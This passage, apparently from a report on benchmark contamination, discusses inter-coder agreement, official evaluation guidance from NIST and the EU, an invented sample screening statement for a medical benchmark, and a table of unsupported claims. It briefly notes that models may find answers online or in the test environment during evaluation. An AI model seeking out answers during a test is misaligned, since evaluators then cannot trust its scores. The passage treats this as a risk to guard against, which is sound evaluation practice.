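Screening checklists should therefore cover facts that a reader can copy from the report, such as the n-gram length, the threshold and the number of items checked by hand. Two readers are more likely to agree that a report gives a threshold of 0.8 than that its screening was "adequate". The audit offers some support for this, since the combined κ rose from 0.46 to 0.56 when Angulo and colleagues merged "partly" and "fully" reported, so that coders only had to agree on whether any of the information was there.

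Because the audit had only two coders, it can't show whether they disagreed because the questions were unclear or because they read differently. One coder later recoded five documents and matched their own earlier answers much more closely (κ = 0.84) than the two coders had matched each other, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem. Filling in the form should also be easier than coding someone else's document, because evaluators know what software and settings they used. Nobody has tested whether it is easier, and Angulo and colleagues wrote some of the form's current rules after seeing the disagreements.

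*Measuring what Matters* had a similar problem. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a different kappa statistic. This average covers all the review's categorical questions, so it does not show how reliably the reviewers judged contamination.

### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance is mostly for people who run tests, and much of it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary practices for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. The practices cover choosing and running benchmarks and analyzing and reporting the results.

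NAAIMES builds on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Its advice to evaluators includes the following:

- Consider the risk of contamination when choosing a benchmark.
- Label versions of an evaluation consistently.
- Keep full logs, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings.
- Guard against models finding answers online or in the test environment, for example by turning off unnecessary internet access and scanning transcripts.

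The guidance explicitly excludes how to build evaluations and interpret their results, so it does not call for a screening report from builders.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", so it places no duty on benchmark builders as such. NAAIMES summarizes Appendix 3 of that chapter as requiring model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Contamination mainly threatens internal validity, which concerns whether a result could be due to a flaw in the test or an outside factor such as memorized answers. A provider could use a benchmark's screening report as part of its evidence, but would also need information about its own model and test run.

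Signing the code is optional. Providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

NIST also offers voluntary testing on unreleased data through a program called AITE, which starts with image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its announcement, NIST describes the closed test environment as a way to *mitigate* the risk of contamination, which is reasonable. Elsewhere, NIST lists *removing* the potential for contamination as one of the program's purposes, which is too strong because unreleased test data can still come from published sources.

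### A model statement

A useful screening report can be short. This one is for Larkspur, an invented medical benchmark:

> Larkspur 1.0 has 448 multiple-choice questions. We drafted 500 and finished searching for them on October 30, 2026. We searched DCLM-baseline (web text to 2022) and the July and August 2026 Common Crawl snapshots for 50-character pieces of each question, without changing capitals or punctuation. We read the matches for every question with at least 20% of its pieces in a corpus. We also compared the drafts by meaning with three open post-training datasets and six older medical benchmarks, listed in the appendix. In a test, the text search found all 20 planted exact copies and 9 of 20 copies with four changed words. The searches flagged 60 drafts, and we dropped the 48 whose matches we confirmed. We then searched the web by hand for 100 of the 440 unflagged drafts, chosen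 at random, and dropped 4 that had copies. We estimate that 14 of the remaining questions also have copies online (95% interval: 4 to 34), assuming that our hand searches missed nothing. We wrote 310 of the questions from published case reports. For at least 207 of these, the report is in a corpus we searched, and we kept those questions only if the report did not state the answer. We did not search private or licensed data, users' conversations with AI models, or text in languages other than English. We are publishing 360 questions and holding back 88, drawn at random.

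A reader can use this to estimate how much the missed copies might inflate a model's score. If a model answered all 14 questions correctly only because it had memorized them, its score on the full benchmark would be about 3 percentage points too high. At the upper end of the interval, with 34 questions, the error would be almost 8 points. This calculation covers only copies that were online at the time of the search and excludes any advantage from training on the case reports.

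### Claims a screen cannot support

| Claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The benchmark is contamination-free." | The search covered only some of the places where copies could be, and it can miss copies even there |
| "No model has trained on these questions." | Most developers do not disclose their training data |
| "High scores reflect reasoning, not memory." | A model may remember the source documents, or the questions may test remembered facts |
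| "The benchmark will stay clean." | A crawler can copy the public questions as soon as they are online |
| "This model's score is uncontaminated." | The model may have trained on newer text or found answers during the test |
| "The matches we removed would have raised scores." | A search finds text but does not measure its effect on a model |
| "Our benchmark has a lower match rate than another one, so it is cleaner." | Match rates depend on the corpora, the matching rule and the threshold |
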